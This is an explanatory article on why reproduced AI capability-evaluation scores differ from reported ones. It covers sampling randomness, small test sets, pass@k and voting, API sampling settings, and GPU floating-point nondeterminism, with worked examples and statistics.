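# Sampling noise, nondeterminism and small test sets when AI capability scores are reproduced

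## What a capability score is and why a second run differs

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The companies that build the models run these tests before release and publish the results, mostly as percentages. Outside organisations sometimes run the same test on the same model and get a different percentage. The difference may mean very little, because a language model does not answer a question the same way every time, or it may mean that the two parties tested different things.

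In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno calls a skill dangerous only if it weakens an obstacle on a believable path to harm, however impressive the skill is. The size of the effect depends on who uses the model, because a novice and a well-equipped laboratory start with very different abilities.

### Who runs the tests and what follows from a score

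Most large developers have written policies that connect test results to safeguards, and all of these policies follow much the same steps. The developer names a capability level that would call for extra protection, tests whether the model has reached it, and adds safeguards if it has. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these steps for the forum's members. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and others, including the conditions under which a company would stop a deployment.

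Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds in a margin by using "early warning evaluations" with "alert thresholds", which should flag a model before it can reach the worrying level between two full assessments. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and usually tightens security for its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and limits on misuse. If Google judges that the model is still far from the worrying level, it may move the alert threshold instead.

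OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines a High and a Critical level. OpenAI releases a High model only after sufficiently reducing the risk of severe harm, and it also requires safeguards during development for a Critical model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through both procedures in 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four biology tests of practical laboratory skill, which OpenAI suspects is one of the main obstacles for novices. Each test has an *indicative threshold*, the score at which OpenAI treats the test as a sign that the model has reached the level. The virology threshold is 31%, roughly the score of an expert who outperforms 80% of fellow virologists. Astra scored above three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High.

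Events moved faster in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, based on a few days of internal results and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By September 1 it had concluded that the model did reach the level, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) records delays to parts of the model's development and release while staff strengthened its protections. Test scores alone did not settle either question, but a score that changes by several points between runs is weak evidence when it is close to the threshold.

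Outside testers provide another check, and for Astra they included SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Irregular, a company that tests hacking ability. SecureBio's work on the earlier GPT-5.5 gives an idea of the conditions. It had access to pre-release versions for a week in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter off, and ran each knowledge test at least ten times. The *reported score* is the result the developer published, and the *reproduced score* is the result someone else got by running the same test on what they take to be the same model.

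### From one item to a percentage

An *item* is one question or task in a test. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the source of the 31% threshold, has 322 items. Each describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements, and the model has to pick out all the true ones.

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. Current models often reason at length in writing before they answer, so a different pick early on can lead to different reasoning and a different answer. One try at one item is an *attempt*.

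The *grader*, which can be a person, a program or another AI model, then marks the attempt. On the virology test, an attempt gets 1 if the model selected every true statement and no false one, and 0 otherwise. On SecureBio's World Class Bio, where the model answers in its own words, the grader uses a rubric of points that an answer must and must not contain. In some hacking tests, a program checks whether the model has retrieved a hidden string from the target system. Some evaluators also give fractions of a mark for partial progress.

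A *run* is one pass over all the items of a test; some reports call it an epoch. The score of a run is the average of its marks:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of the marks}}{\text{number of items}}$$

When an evaluator makes several runs, the published score is usually their average, and readers can sometimes infer this from the score itself. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 55.78% on the 322-question virology test, but no whole number of correct answers out of 322 gives that percentage. If each answer is scored 0 or 1, the smallest number of complete runs that gives 55.78% is five, with 898 correct answers in 1,610 attempts.

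### Three runs of a twenty-item test

Suppose that a test has 20 items, and that a certain model always solves 8 of them, never solves 6, and solves each of the remaining 6 half the time. The chance that a model solves a given item on one attempt is its *pass probability* for that item, so the pass probabilities here are 1, 0 and 0.5. Three runs might go like this:

| Items | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
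|---|---|---|---|
| 8 items, always solved | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 items, solved half the time | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 items, never solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 11 of 20 = 55% | 10 of 20 = 50% | 13 of 20 = 65% |

The model and the test were the same in every run. Over many runs the average would approach 55%, but an evaluator who made only the third run would publish 65%. With these pass probabilities, two runs differ by ten or more points nearly 40% of the time.

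Real tests contain items that a model solves on some attempts but not others. OpenAI reports that when Irregular tested Astra on ten long hacking scenarios, the model solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. If Astra had either always or never solved each scenario, the average would have been 90%.

### Standard error and confidence interval

A coin behaves like one of the in-between items. If you toss a fair coin 100 times, you will seldom get exactly 50 heads. If you repeat the 100 tosses many times, the counts scatter around 50, typically missing it by about 5. This spread is the *standard error*, which is the standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) of a result over many repeated measurements. The standard error of the percentage of heads grows as the number of tosses falls, from 5 points with 100 tosses to 10 points with 25, which is why the small size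 of many capability tests matters.

Usually the person with the coin has a single result and does not know whether the coin is fair. If the result is 46 heads in 100 tosses, a *95% confidence interval* reaches about two standard errors to either side, from 36 to 56. Somebody else with the same coin might get 61 heads and an interval from 51 to 71, which misses the true value of 50. The 95% describes the method. About 95 in 100 intervals built this way contain the true value, though any single interval either contains it or does not.

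### The same items or new ones

A coin has one true probability of heads, but a capability test has two possible true values, and a reader has to know which one an error bar refers to.

NIST's *New Report*, which presents a February 2026 publication by the US standards agency, defines *benchmark accuracy* as a model's performance on the fixed set of items in the test (55% in the toy example) and *generalized accuracy* as its performance across the wider population of similar items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had earlier worked out the statistics for generalized accuracy, treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a large, unseen pool.

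When an evaluator runs the same 20 items again, only the results on the six in-between items can change. If the evaluator writes 20 new items instead, the mix of items can change too. The new set might contain ten easy items and four in-between ones, and the same model would then average 60%. An error bar for generalized accuracy has to allow for this luck in the choice of items, so it is wider than one for benchmark accuracy. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

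SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score on the virology test as 52.0% ± 0.3%. A margin that small can only describe how much the score varied over ten or more runs on the same 322 items. A different set of 322 items, with a different mix of easy and hard ones, would very probably change the score by more than 0.3 points.

SecureBio also tests on different items. According to its statement of principles, it keeps a private holdout set, which it shares with no outside party, and regularly checks whether a model's results on these items differ from its results on the rest. A model that did much better on the shared items might have seen them in training. Rerunning a published test repeats the same items, so the reported and reproduced scores should agree in benchmark accuracy, as long as both parties tested the same system.

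### Four reasons why two scores differ

Evaluators often treat a model as if it gave one fixed answer to each question, a habit that *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* criticises. Two scores on what looks like the same test can in fact differ for four reasons:

1. Chance in sampling: the software picks tokens partly at random, so a second attempt at an item may end in a different answer.
2. Numerical nondeterminism: the computers that run the model do not always produce exactly the same numbers for the same request, and a tiny difference can tip the choice of a token.
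3. The choice of items: the two parties may have used different sets of questions, and one set may suit the model better.
4. A real difference in the system tested: another version of the model, other safeguards, another way of counting, or another *harness*, which is the software around a model during a test, with its prompts, tools, token limits and number of tries.

Sampling and numerical nondeterminism both look like chance from outside, so *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026) treats a score as one draw of a random quantity that depends on token choice, hardware and software settings. Numerical nondeterminism can noticeably change a score. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the same instruction on the same set of mathematics problems gave accuracies from 61.0% to 64.3% in different runs, and between some pairs of runs 9.8% of the items flipped from right to wrong or back.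 On two classification tests, no more than 1.5% flipped.

Benchmarks with the same name can contain different questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that the reports on OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both used an early variant of the virology test, with a slightly different question set from the final one.

The harness matters enough that OpenAI, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), asks outside evaluators to describe theirs in every report. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes its harness, OpenAI's Codex software, and separately reports a virology score of about 54% for the model without Codex.

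The rule for counting refusals can reverse the order of two scores. On the virology test, OpenAI measured 55.78% for Astra and SecureBio measured 57.8%. However, Astra refused some of the questions, and SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its average. OpenAI also published a score of 63.11% that counts refusals as successes. The difference between OpenAI's two scores implies that Astra refused about 7.3% of attempts. Leaving those out, as SecureBio does, raises OpenAI's result to about 60.2%, which is 2.4 points above SecureBio's. This conversion assumes that refusals earned no marks in the 55.78%. SecureBio also tested a pre-release version of Astra, so a change in the model may explain part of the remaining gap.

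## Temperature, random seeds and repeated attempts

The model computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these logits into probabilities and draws each token from them. For years evaluators could adjust how random this draw was, but several of the leading 2026 models no longer let outsiders do so.

### From logits to probabilities

The software converts logits into probabilities with a formula called *softmax*:

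$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the *temperature*. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The odds between two tokens depend only on the gap between their logits divided by $T$, so halving the temperature squares the odds.

Suppose that only three tokens are possible, A, B and C, with logits of 2, 1 and 0:

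| Token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 66.5% | 77.1% | 99.995% |
| B | 1 | 24.5% | 18.5% | 0.005% |
| C | 0 | 9.0% | 4.4% | almost 0 |

Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most probable token without changing how the tokens rank. The formula is undefined at zero, so the software instead picks the most probable token every time, which is called *greedy decoding*. Even then, a hosted model does not always return the same text for the same prompt.

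With *top-p*, the software draws only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to reach a chosen total. With a top-p of 0.9 and T = 1, A and B together reach 91.0%, so the software drops C and rescales the other two to 73.1% and 26.9%. With a top-p of 0.5, only A remains. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, recommends changing temperature or top-p but not both.

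### What a seed fixes

The random draw comes from a *pseudo-random number generator*, a program that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same sequence.

To use one of these numbers, the software lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1. At T = 1, token A covers 0 to 0.665 and token B covers 0.665 to 0.910. If the generator produces 0.70, the software picks B. At T = 0.7, A's range extends to 0.771, so the software picks A for the same 0.70. The seed fixes the random number, but the token also depends on the probabilities.

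According to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a seed can reproduce a text only if the model's weights, its complete input, the sampling procedure and the numerical behaviour of the computers also stay the same. A customer of a hosted model controls only some of these. An *agent*, a model that works in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line, adds more sources of change, because a web page can change between runs or a database request can time out.

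### How much one item adds to the noise

An item with pass probability $p$ earns a mark of 1 with probability $p$ and a mark of 0 otherwise, so its average mark over many attempts is $p$. The variance is the average squared distance from that mean:

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

If a model passes an item with probability $p$, the item's *within-item variance* is $p(1-p)$. It is largest, 0.25, at $p = 0.5$, and falls to 0.21 at 0.3 and 0.09 at 0.9. It is zero for an item that the model always passes or always fails. If a grader gives partial marks between 0 and 1, the variance of an item with average mark $m$ is at most $m(1-m)$.

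If the attempts are independent, the variance of a whole run's score is the sum of these terms divided by the square of the number of items. In the twenty-item test with six in-between items, the sum is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so the standard deviation is √(1.5/400), or 6.1 points. A model with a 55% chance on every one of the twenty items would get the same average score, but its runs would have a standard deviation of 11.1 points.

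*AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, ran one model, GLM-5.1, five times on 32 test points. The model passed 15 every time and failed one every time, and its results on the other 16 varied between runs. The evaluators chose a mid-range model to expose variance, so the share of unstable test points is probably higher than it would be for a very strong or very weak model. Five runs also cannot prove that a test point is stable, since a model with a 0.9 probability of passing it would pass all five runs 59% of the time.

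In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who had run 14 models five times on each task pointed out that two models can have the same accuracy even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks in each run. They asked NIST to recommend that evaluators publish the variance in each task's results across runs.

### How an early token changes the outcome

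Once two runs differ in a single token, the model computes different probabilities from that point on, because its own earlier text is part of its input.

The longer the text, the more likely two runs are to diverge. If each pair of runs had a 1 in 1,000 chance of diverging at each token, 63% of pairs would have diverged after 1,000 tokens and more than 99% after 5,000. Many divergences don't affect the answer, because a model can reach the same one in different words. However, a reasoning model may also try another method, or make an early mistake and build on it.

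In an agent task, the model's text also triggers actions. Hydari and Iqbal describe a loop in which the model writes text, the software extracts an action from it, such as a search, and the environment returns a result that is added to the input for the next round. A change of wording can therefore lead to a different search, which gives the model different information to work from.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, compared two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on the same task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks graded by automated checks. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. At token 94, one run went on to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source code. The first run then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory,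 read more of the code and solved the task.

Such early splits were normal. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature zero. The researchers expect longer tasks to vary more but leave testing this to future work.

### How far whole scores spread

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between repeated runs. They combined three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings into twelve configurations and ran each one ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Qwen3-32B, for example, averaged 23.9% in one harness, with single runs between 21.4% and 26.4%.

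These numbers fit the variance formula. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in one configuration. If it had a 34.4% chance of passing each task, the standard deviation across runs would have been 2.1 points, but the measured value was 1.5. Most of the difference probably comes from tasks that the model nearly always solved or nearly always failed, although ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. For a test with the same mix of tasks but only 50 of them, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points.

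Temperature also changed the average score for some models but not others. DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero in the same harness. Devstral-2, another coding model, scored almost the same at 0.2 (63.5%) and at zero (63.8%). An outside evaluator who sets the temperature to zero for a cleaner comparison may therefore measure a different level of performance than the developer did, and extra runs would not remove that gap.

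*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) used 30 runs per configuration on six tests of reasoning, coding and writing. It compared twelve models with plain prompts, then ten *strategies* on a single small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. A strategy is a procedure for using a model, such as searching through partial solutions. On a question-answering test, the leading strategy outscored its closest rival in 77% of run-against-run comparisons, so an evaluator who ran each strategy once would fail to see the better one ahead in nearly a quarter of cases. In a similar comparison of two models, o4-mini outscored Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of cases.

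They also broke down the variance of the individual marks by source. About three quarters came from identifiable causes, mainly which items were hard and which systems did well on which items. Differences in luck between whole runs accounted for only 1.2% of the variance among strategies and 0.6% among models. The remaining quarter had no identified cause, and includes cases where the same system passes an item on one attempt and fails it on the next. Luck therefore mostly affects individual items rather than whole runs, which supports the variance formula's assumption that attempts are independent.

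Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 did not narrow the spread. Potamitis and colleagues suspect that the spread comes from the servers that run the models and from random choices inside some strategies. An AI judge graded one of the six tests, so part of the measured spread may also come from the judge.

The best model in the comparison, Gemini 3 Flash, also had the lowest run-to-run noise. But today's strongest models can vary between attempts on capability tests, because developers choose hard tasks for them. Even GPT-6 Astra solved some of Irregular's hacking scenarios on only some of its attempts.

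Scores can vary much more between attempts on a single task than on a whole test. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software and gives partial credit, describes an expense reimbursement task that each model tried three times. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt and 0.10 on another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, while a third model, Doubao, scored 0.10 every time. The paper uses this task to illustrate variance, so it may be more extreme than most.

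### Average, pass@k and majority vote

Evaluators often make several attempts at an item, and they can combine the results in different ways. The average keeps estimating the pass probability. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With a *majority vote*, the evaluator collects $k$ answers and keeps the most common one. In the strict version used here, an item counts as solved only if more than half of the answers are right. The stricter measure *pass^k* is the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, which is $p^k$.

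Take one item with a pass probability of 0.3:

| Method | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the attempts | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Pass@k | 30% | 83.2% | 97.2% |
| Strict majority vote | 30% | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| Pass^k | 30% | 0.24% | 0.0006% |

The model is the same in every cell. The five-attempt figures are $1 - 0.7^5$ for pass@5, the chance of three or more successes in five for the vote, and $0.3^5$ for pass^5. Voting moves an item's success rate towards whichever outcome the model produces more than half the time, so at $p = 0.7$ a vote of five would raise the success rate from 70% to 83.7%.

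The effect of a vote also depends on the wrong answers. A correct answer with only 30% of the votes can still be the most common one if the wrong attempts all give different answers, and it wins more reliably as the number of attempts grows. The same 30% loses if most of the wrong attempts agree. In *ReasonBENCH*, a voting strategy on GPT-4.1 Nano averaged 0.23, compared with 0.28 for the same kind of step-by-step prompting without a vote, and it had the highest run-to-run noise of the ten strategies.

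A reader cannot convert a published average into pass@k, because pass@k depends on how the pass probabilities are spread over the items. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each item, its average is 30% and its pass@10 is 97.2%. If it always solves 30% of the items and never solves the others, its average and its pass@10 are both 30%.

The SWE-bench Verified data fall between these extremes. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had the same pass probability, pass@5 would have been 87.9% and pass^5 would have been 0.5%.

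To estimate pass@k from recorded data, Bjarnason and colleagues take the $m$ attempts made at an item, of which $c$ succeeded, and compute the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from these records include a success:

$$1 - \binom{m-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

An item with 3 successes in 10 attempts gives a pass@5 estimate of 1 − 21/252 = 91.7%. The 83.2% in the table is lower because it assumes a pass probability of exactly 0.3, which three successes in ten do not prove. If the true probability is 0.3, the formula's estimates average 83.2% over many sets of 10 attempts.

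Whether pass@k or the single-attempt success rate matters more depends on the threat. Someone who can easily try again, and can tell when an attempt has worked, will succeed at a rate close to pass@k. This applies to many hacking tasks, where the attacker can see whether they got in. A novice who asks a laboratory question and cannot recognise a wrong answer will succeed at the single-attempt rate. On Irregular's scenarios, Astra scored 59% when attempts were averaged and 90% when one success was enough, so a developer and an outside tester could publish very different scores from identical transcripts.

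### What outsiders can set in 2026

Users of hosted models reach them through an *application programming interface* (API), which accepts requests from other software. The developers' documentation now restricts the sampling settings on their newest models:

| Model | Temperature and top-p |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | not available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | available only with reasoning switched off |
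| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | users must leave them out; some values cause an error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | can cause an error |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | still adjustable |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove both settings whenever the model reasons before answering, which Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always do. The Claude entries come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* and *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Earlier, Anthropic let users choose any temperature from 0 to 1, with 1 as the default, and warned that even 0 would not give fully deterministic results.

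Fixing the random seed adds little assurance that outputs will repeat. OpenAI (2023) told developers that outputs would "mostly be identical" if they repeated a request with the same seed and settings and the response carried the same *system fingerprint*, an identifier for the configuration of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI now marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes its seed as best-effort, without a guarantee. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that longer responses are generally less repeatable even with a seed, and reasoning models produce long responses.

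The main remaining control is the *effort level*, which governs how much a model reasons. Its default can differ between models from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 to high, so an evaluator who switches between them without setting the effort level changes both the model and the effort.

Intermediaries can also ignore the settings an evaluator requests. OpenRouter, which resells access to models from many developers, ignores temperature and top-p for Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An evaluator whose harness requests temperature zero gets no error message and may report a setting that never took effect. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter also ignored one of its own effort settings for Claude 4.6 and newer models, so the same script could have run at different effort levels before and after that date.

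An auditor who cannot set the temperature can still estimate each item's pass probability at the service's default by attempting the item repeatedly. Publishing the number of successes per item lets others compute the average, pass@k or the result of a vote from the same data. OpenAI's older chat interface can return up to 128 answers to one request on models that support this. With other models or interfaces, the auditor can send the request repeatedly.

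If the developer also tested through the public service at the same effort level, both parties sampled from much the same distribution, whatever the hidden temperature was. But a developer can run its own model with other settings, so the auditor has to ask which settings it used, how many attempts it made and how it combined them. If an intermediary might drop the temperature setting, the auditor can check by sending one open-ended prompt many times at a low temperature and many times at a high one. If the answers vary equally at both, the setting probably has no effect.

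An auditor has more control over models with public weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can choose the temperature, seed and serving software. For agent tasks, Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording tool results and replaying them later, so that a changed web page is not mistaken for a change in the model.

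## Why temperature zero does not give identical answers

At temperature zero, the same prompt often produces different texts even though no random draw remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025), published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which the team sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

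All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split later into at least 72.

### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in a *floating-point* format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits plus an exponent. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 and 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is therefore not associative, which means that the grouping of a sum can change the result.

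Language models are usually run in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits per number, 7 of them for the digits after the leading one. FP16 has 10 such bits and the 32-bit format FP32 has 23. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, compared with about 0.0000001 in FP32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If BF16 arithmetic starts with the two small numbers, they make 0.0043, and adding 1 then rounds to 1.0078. If it starts with 1, rounding removes each small number in turn and the total stays at 1. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

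A model computes an enormous number of such sums for every token. In a matrix multiplication, the most common operation, each output number is a sum of thousands of products. Order can change the result of even a short sum. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

### How other people's requests change the sum

Most models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that divide work among many cores. A program called a *kernel* carries out each operation, and how it divides the work determines the order of the additions. When there are many rows of numbers to process, a kernel can give each core complete sums. With few rows, this would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial totals. In matrix multiplication, this is called *split-K*. Adding in parts rounds differently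 from computing one long sum.

The number of rows depends on the *batch*, the set of requests that the server processes together, because each request contributes one row per step while the model is writing. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a single row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results differed by as much as 1,669, in a test where individual products reached a million. Each calculation gave exactly the same numbers when repeated.

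A kernel has *batch invariance* if a request's result does not depend on the other requests in the batch, and standard kernels mostly lack it. A commercial server batches requests as they arrive, so the batch size varies with traffic. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits at quiet and busy hours. The difference comes from the shape of the batch, not the content of the other requests.

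Many servers also use *prefix caching*, which stores the results already computed for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins the same way. The calculation then depends partly on which requests came earlier.

### From a small shift to a different text

A small shift in the logits usually doesn't change which token is chosen, because the top token is far ahead. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports the gap between the two highest logits at 2.6 million positions in texts from three models. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, and a gap of 4 makes the first token about 55 times as likely as the second. But at about 1% of positions the gap was under 0.1, which makes the first token at most about 1.1 times as likely as the second.

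When the same model ran in BF16 on two different types of GPU, the gap between the two most likely tokens typically shifted by 0.063. The researchers measured a gap smaller than that at 0.4% to 1.1% of positions. The shift narrows the gap half the time, so about 0.2% to 0.5% of tokens would change. At that rate, a 300-token answer would have a 43% to 80% chance of containing at least one changed token. Shifts are rarer on a single type of GPU. When only the batches varied, the gap stayed exactly the same at 95% to 99% of positions.

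Yuan and colleagues show one such near-tie in BF16. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, both had about 46.6%, with "have" slightly ahead. The first run's probabilities imply a logit gap of 0.125, which is also the spacing between BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step was enough to close the gap.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter model one at a time, then repeated them with the server under load, so that requests shared batches. The two answers to a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most had almost no further stretch of matching tokens. However, the comparison goes position by position, so one extra word misaligns everything after it, even if the meaning is the same.

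### Do racing threads cause the differences?

A common explanation is that parallel computing itself causes the differences. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, they finish in an unpredictable order, and the additions happen in that order. Yuan and colleagues write that thread scheduling determines the order of a sum. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, also list thread scheduling among the causes.

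Thinking Machines Lab objects that threads can race in this way only if a kernel uses *atomic adds*, instructions that let many cores add into the same memory cell in order of arrival. Some training operations use them, but generating text normally doesn't require them. The team multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU, and all the results were bitwise identical. Gond and colleagues agree that the kernels for generating text avoid atomic adds.

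Thinking Machines Lab concedes that not every matrix multiplication program repeats exactly. Cooper and colleagues describe the classic form of split-K as merging its partial totals with atomic adds, in an order that depends on which core finishes first. However, they also write that repeated runs on a single device are typically deterministic.

Both sides agree that, because of rounding, doing the arithmetic in a different order can change the result, but they disagree about what changes the order. The 1,000 repeated multiplications are the best evidence that it is usually the batch, although they cover only one operation at one size. Yuan and colleagues' experiments cannot resolve the disagreement because they varied the batch size and the hardware, which would change the order under either explanation.

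If batching causes the variation, a tester with private hardware can repeat a result by repeating the batches, whereas racing threads would make results unstable even on an idle private machine. *WinDOM* (2026) tested how well a small model located elements on computer screens, running it three times with greedy decoding on different GPUs of the same type. In all three runs, the model got 278 of 510 items right on one test and 852 of 1,530 on another.

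Submitting the same requests together does not always give identical answers. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* reports scores of 62.3%, 63.7% and 63.3% for one instruction scored three times on a mathematics test, with all the requests sent at once each time. Modern serving software adds and removes requests as answers finish, so the batches probably differed from step to step.

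### What it costs to fix the order

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of kernel that add up long rows of numbers:

- *Normalization* rescales the list of numbers that represents a token by their typical size. The new kernel always keeps each list on one core and accepts that some cores are idle when the batch is small.
- For matrix multiplication, the team compiled one way of dividing the work and used it for every batch size. The new kernel lost about 20% of its speed compared with NVIDIA's own library.
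- *Attention*, the operation that draws on all the earlier tokens, was the hardest, because its sums grow with the text. A fast kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 at one moment and choose another number of pieces at the next. The new kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead, at three of 256 and one of 232.

Attention needed one more change, because its sums round differently depending on how tokens are grouped into blocks. For example, a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones, needs five blocks if it handles the two groups separately but four if it handles all 128 together. The team therefore merged the cached and new tokens before the kernel started.

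With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. That result alone does not rule out racing threads as a cause of the earlier differences, since the new kernels would also have removed any races. To measure the slowdown, the team requested 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. The team had not put much effort into speed.

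Others have measured larger losses for parts of the system. Gond and colleagues found the new matrix multiplication kernel 63% slower than NVIDIA's on their GPU. The deterministic mode of the serving program SGLang, which also relies on batch-invariant kernels, reduced throughput by 24% to 36% in their tests. One request that needs determinism also slows the other requests in its batch. With eleven requests running, throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second when one of them required a repeatable answer.

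Their own system, LLM-42, avoids most of this slowdown by checking the text after the model generates it. The model writes at normal speed, with ordinary batching. Every few dozen tokens, the system recomputes the latest stretch in a calculation of fixed shape, so that rounding is always the same. If the tokens match, the system releases them. If one differs, it keeps the text up to that point, takes the recomputed token and lets the model continue from there. More than half of requests needed no correction, and throughput in the eleven-request example was 911 tokens per second. Users would turn the checking on for individual requests. The method guarantees identical text only on the same type of GPU.

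### From different texts to different scores

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. One of their tests was AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.33 points. The table gives the standard deviation of the 12 scores in percentage points:

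| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | BF16, in problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.6 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points is large for temperature zero, a setting that many people take to be exact. On a 30-problem test, independent attempts can produce a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points, which happens when the model has a 50% chance on every problem. The true spread is probably smaller, because 9.15 is the largest BF16 value that the researchers show and a standard deviation estimated from 12 scores is itself uncertain by about a fifth. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points, or about 5 problems.

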